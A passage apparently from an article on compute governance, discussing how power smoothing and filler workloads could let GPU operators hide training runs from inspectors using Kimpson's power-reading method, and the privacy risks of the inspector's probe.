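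The conflict is greater for inspectors because several of these defences would also help an operator hide a training run. Power smoothing could flatten the dips that distinguish training from inference. An operator who runs filler has an innocent explanation for a GPU that never goes idle, and could replace some of the filler with training. An inspector using Kimpson's method would have to include the smoothing and filler in the reference recordings, which could make disguised training harder to detect.

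The inspector's probe is also a privacy risk, since it takes 200,000 readings a second and software restrictions can't block it. Kimpson's detector condenses the roughly one million readings in each five-second window to 25 numbers, so the device could keep only those numbers and delete the readings. The operator would have to trust that the device had deleted the readings, and the 25 numbers could still reveal roughly when the GPU was busy.
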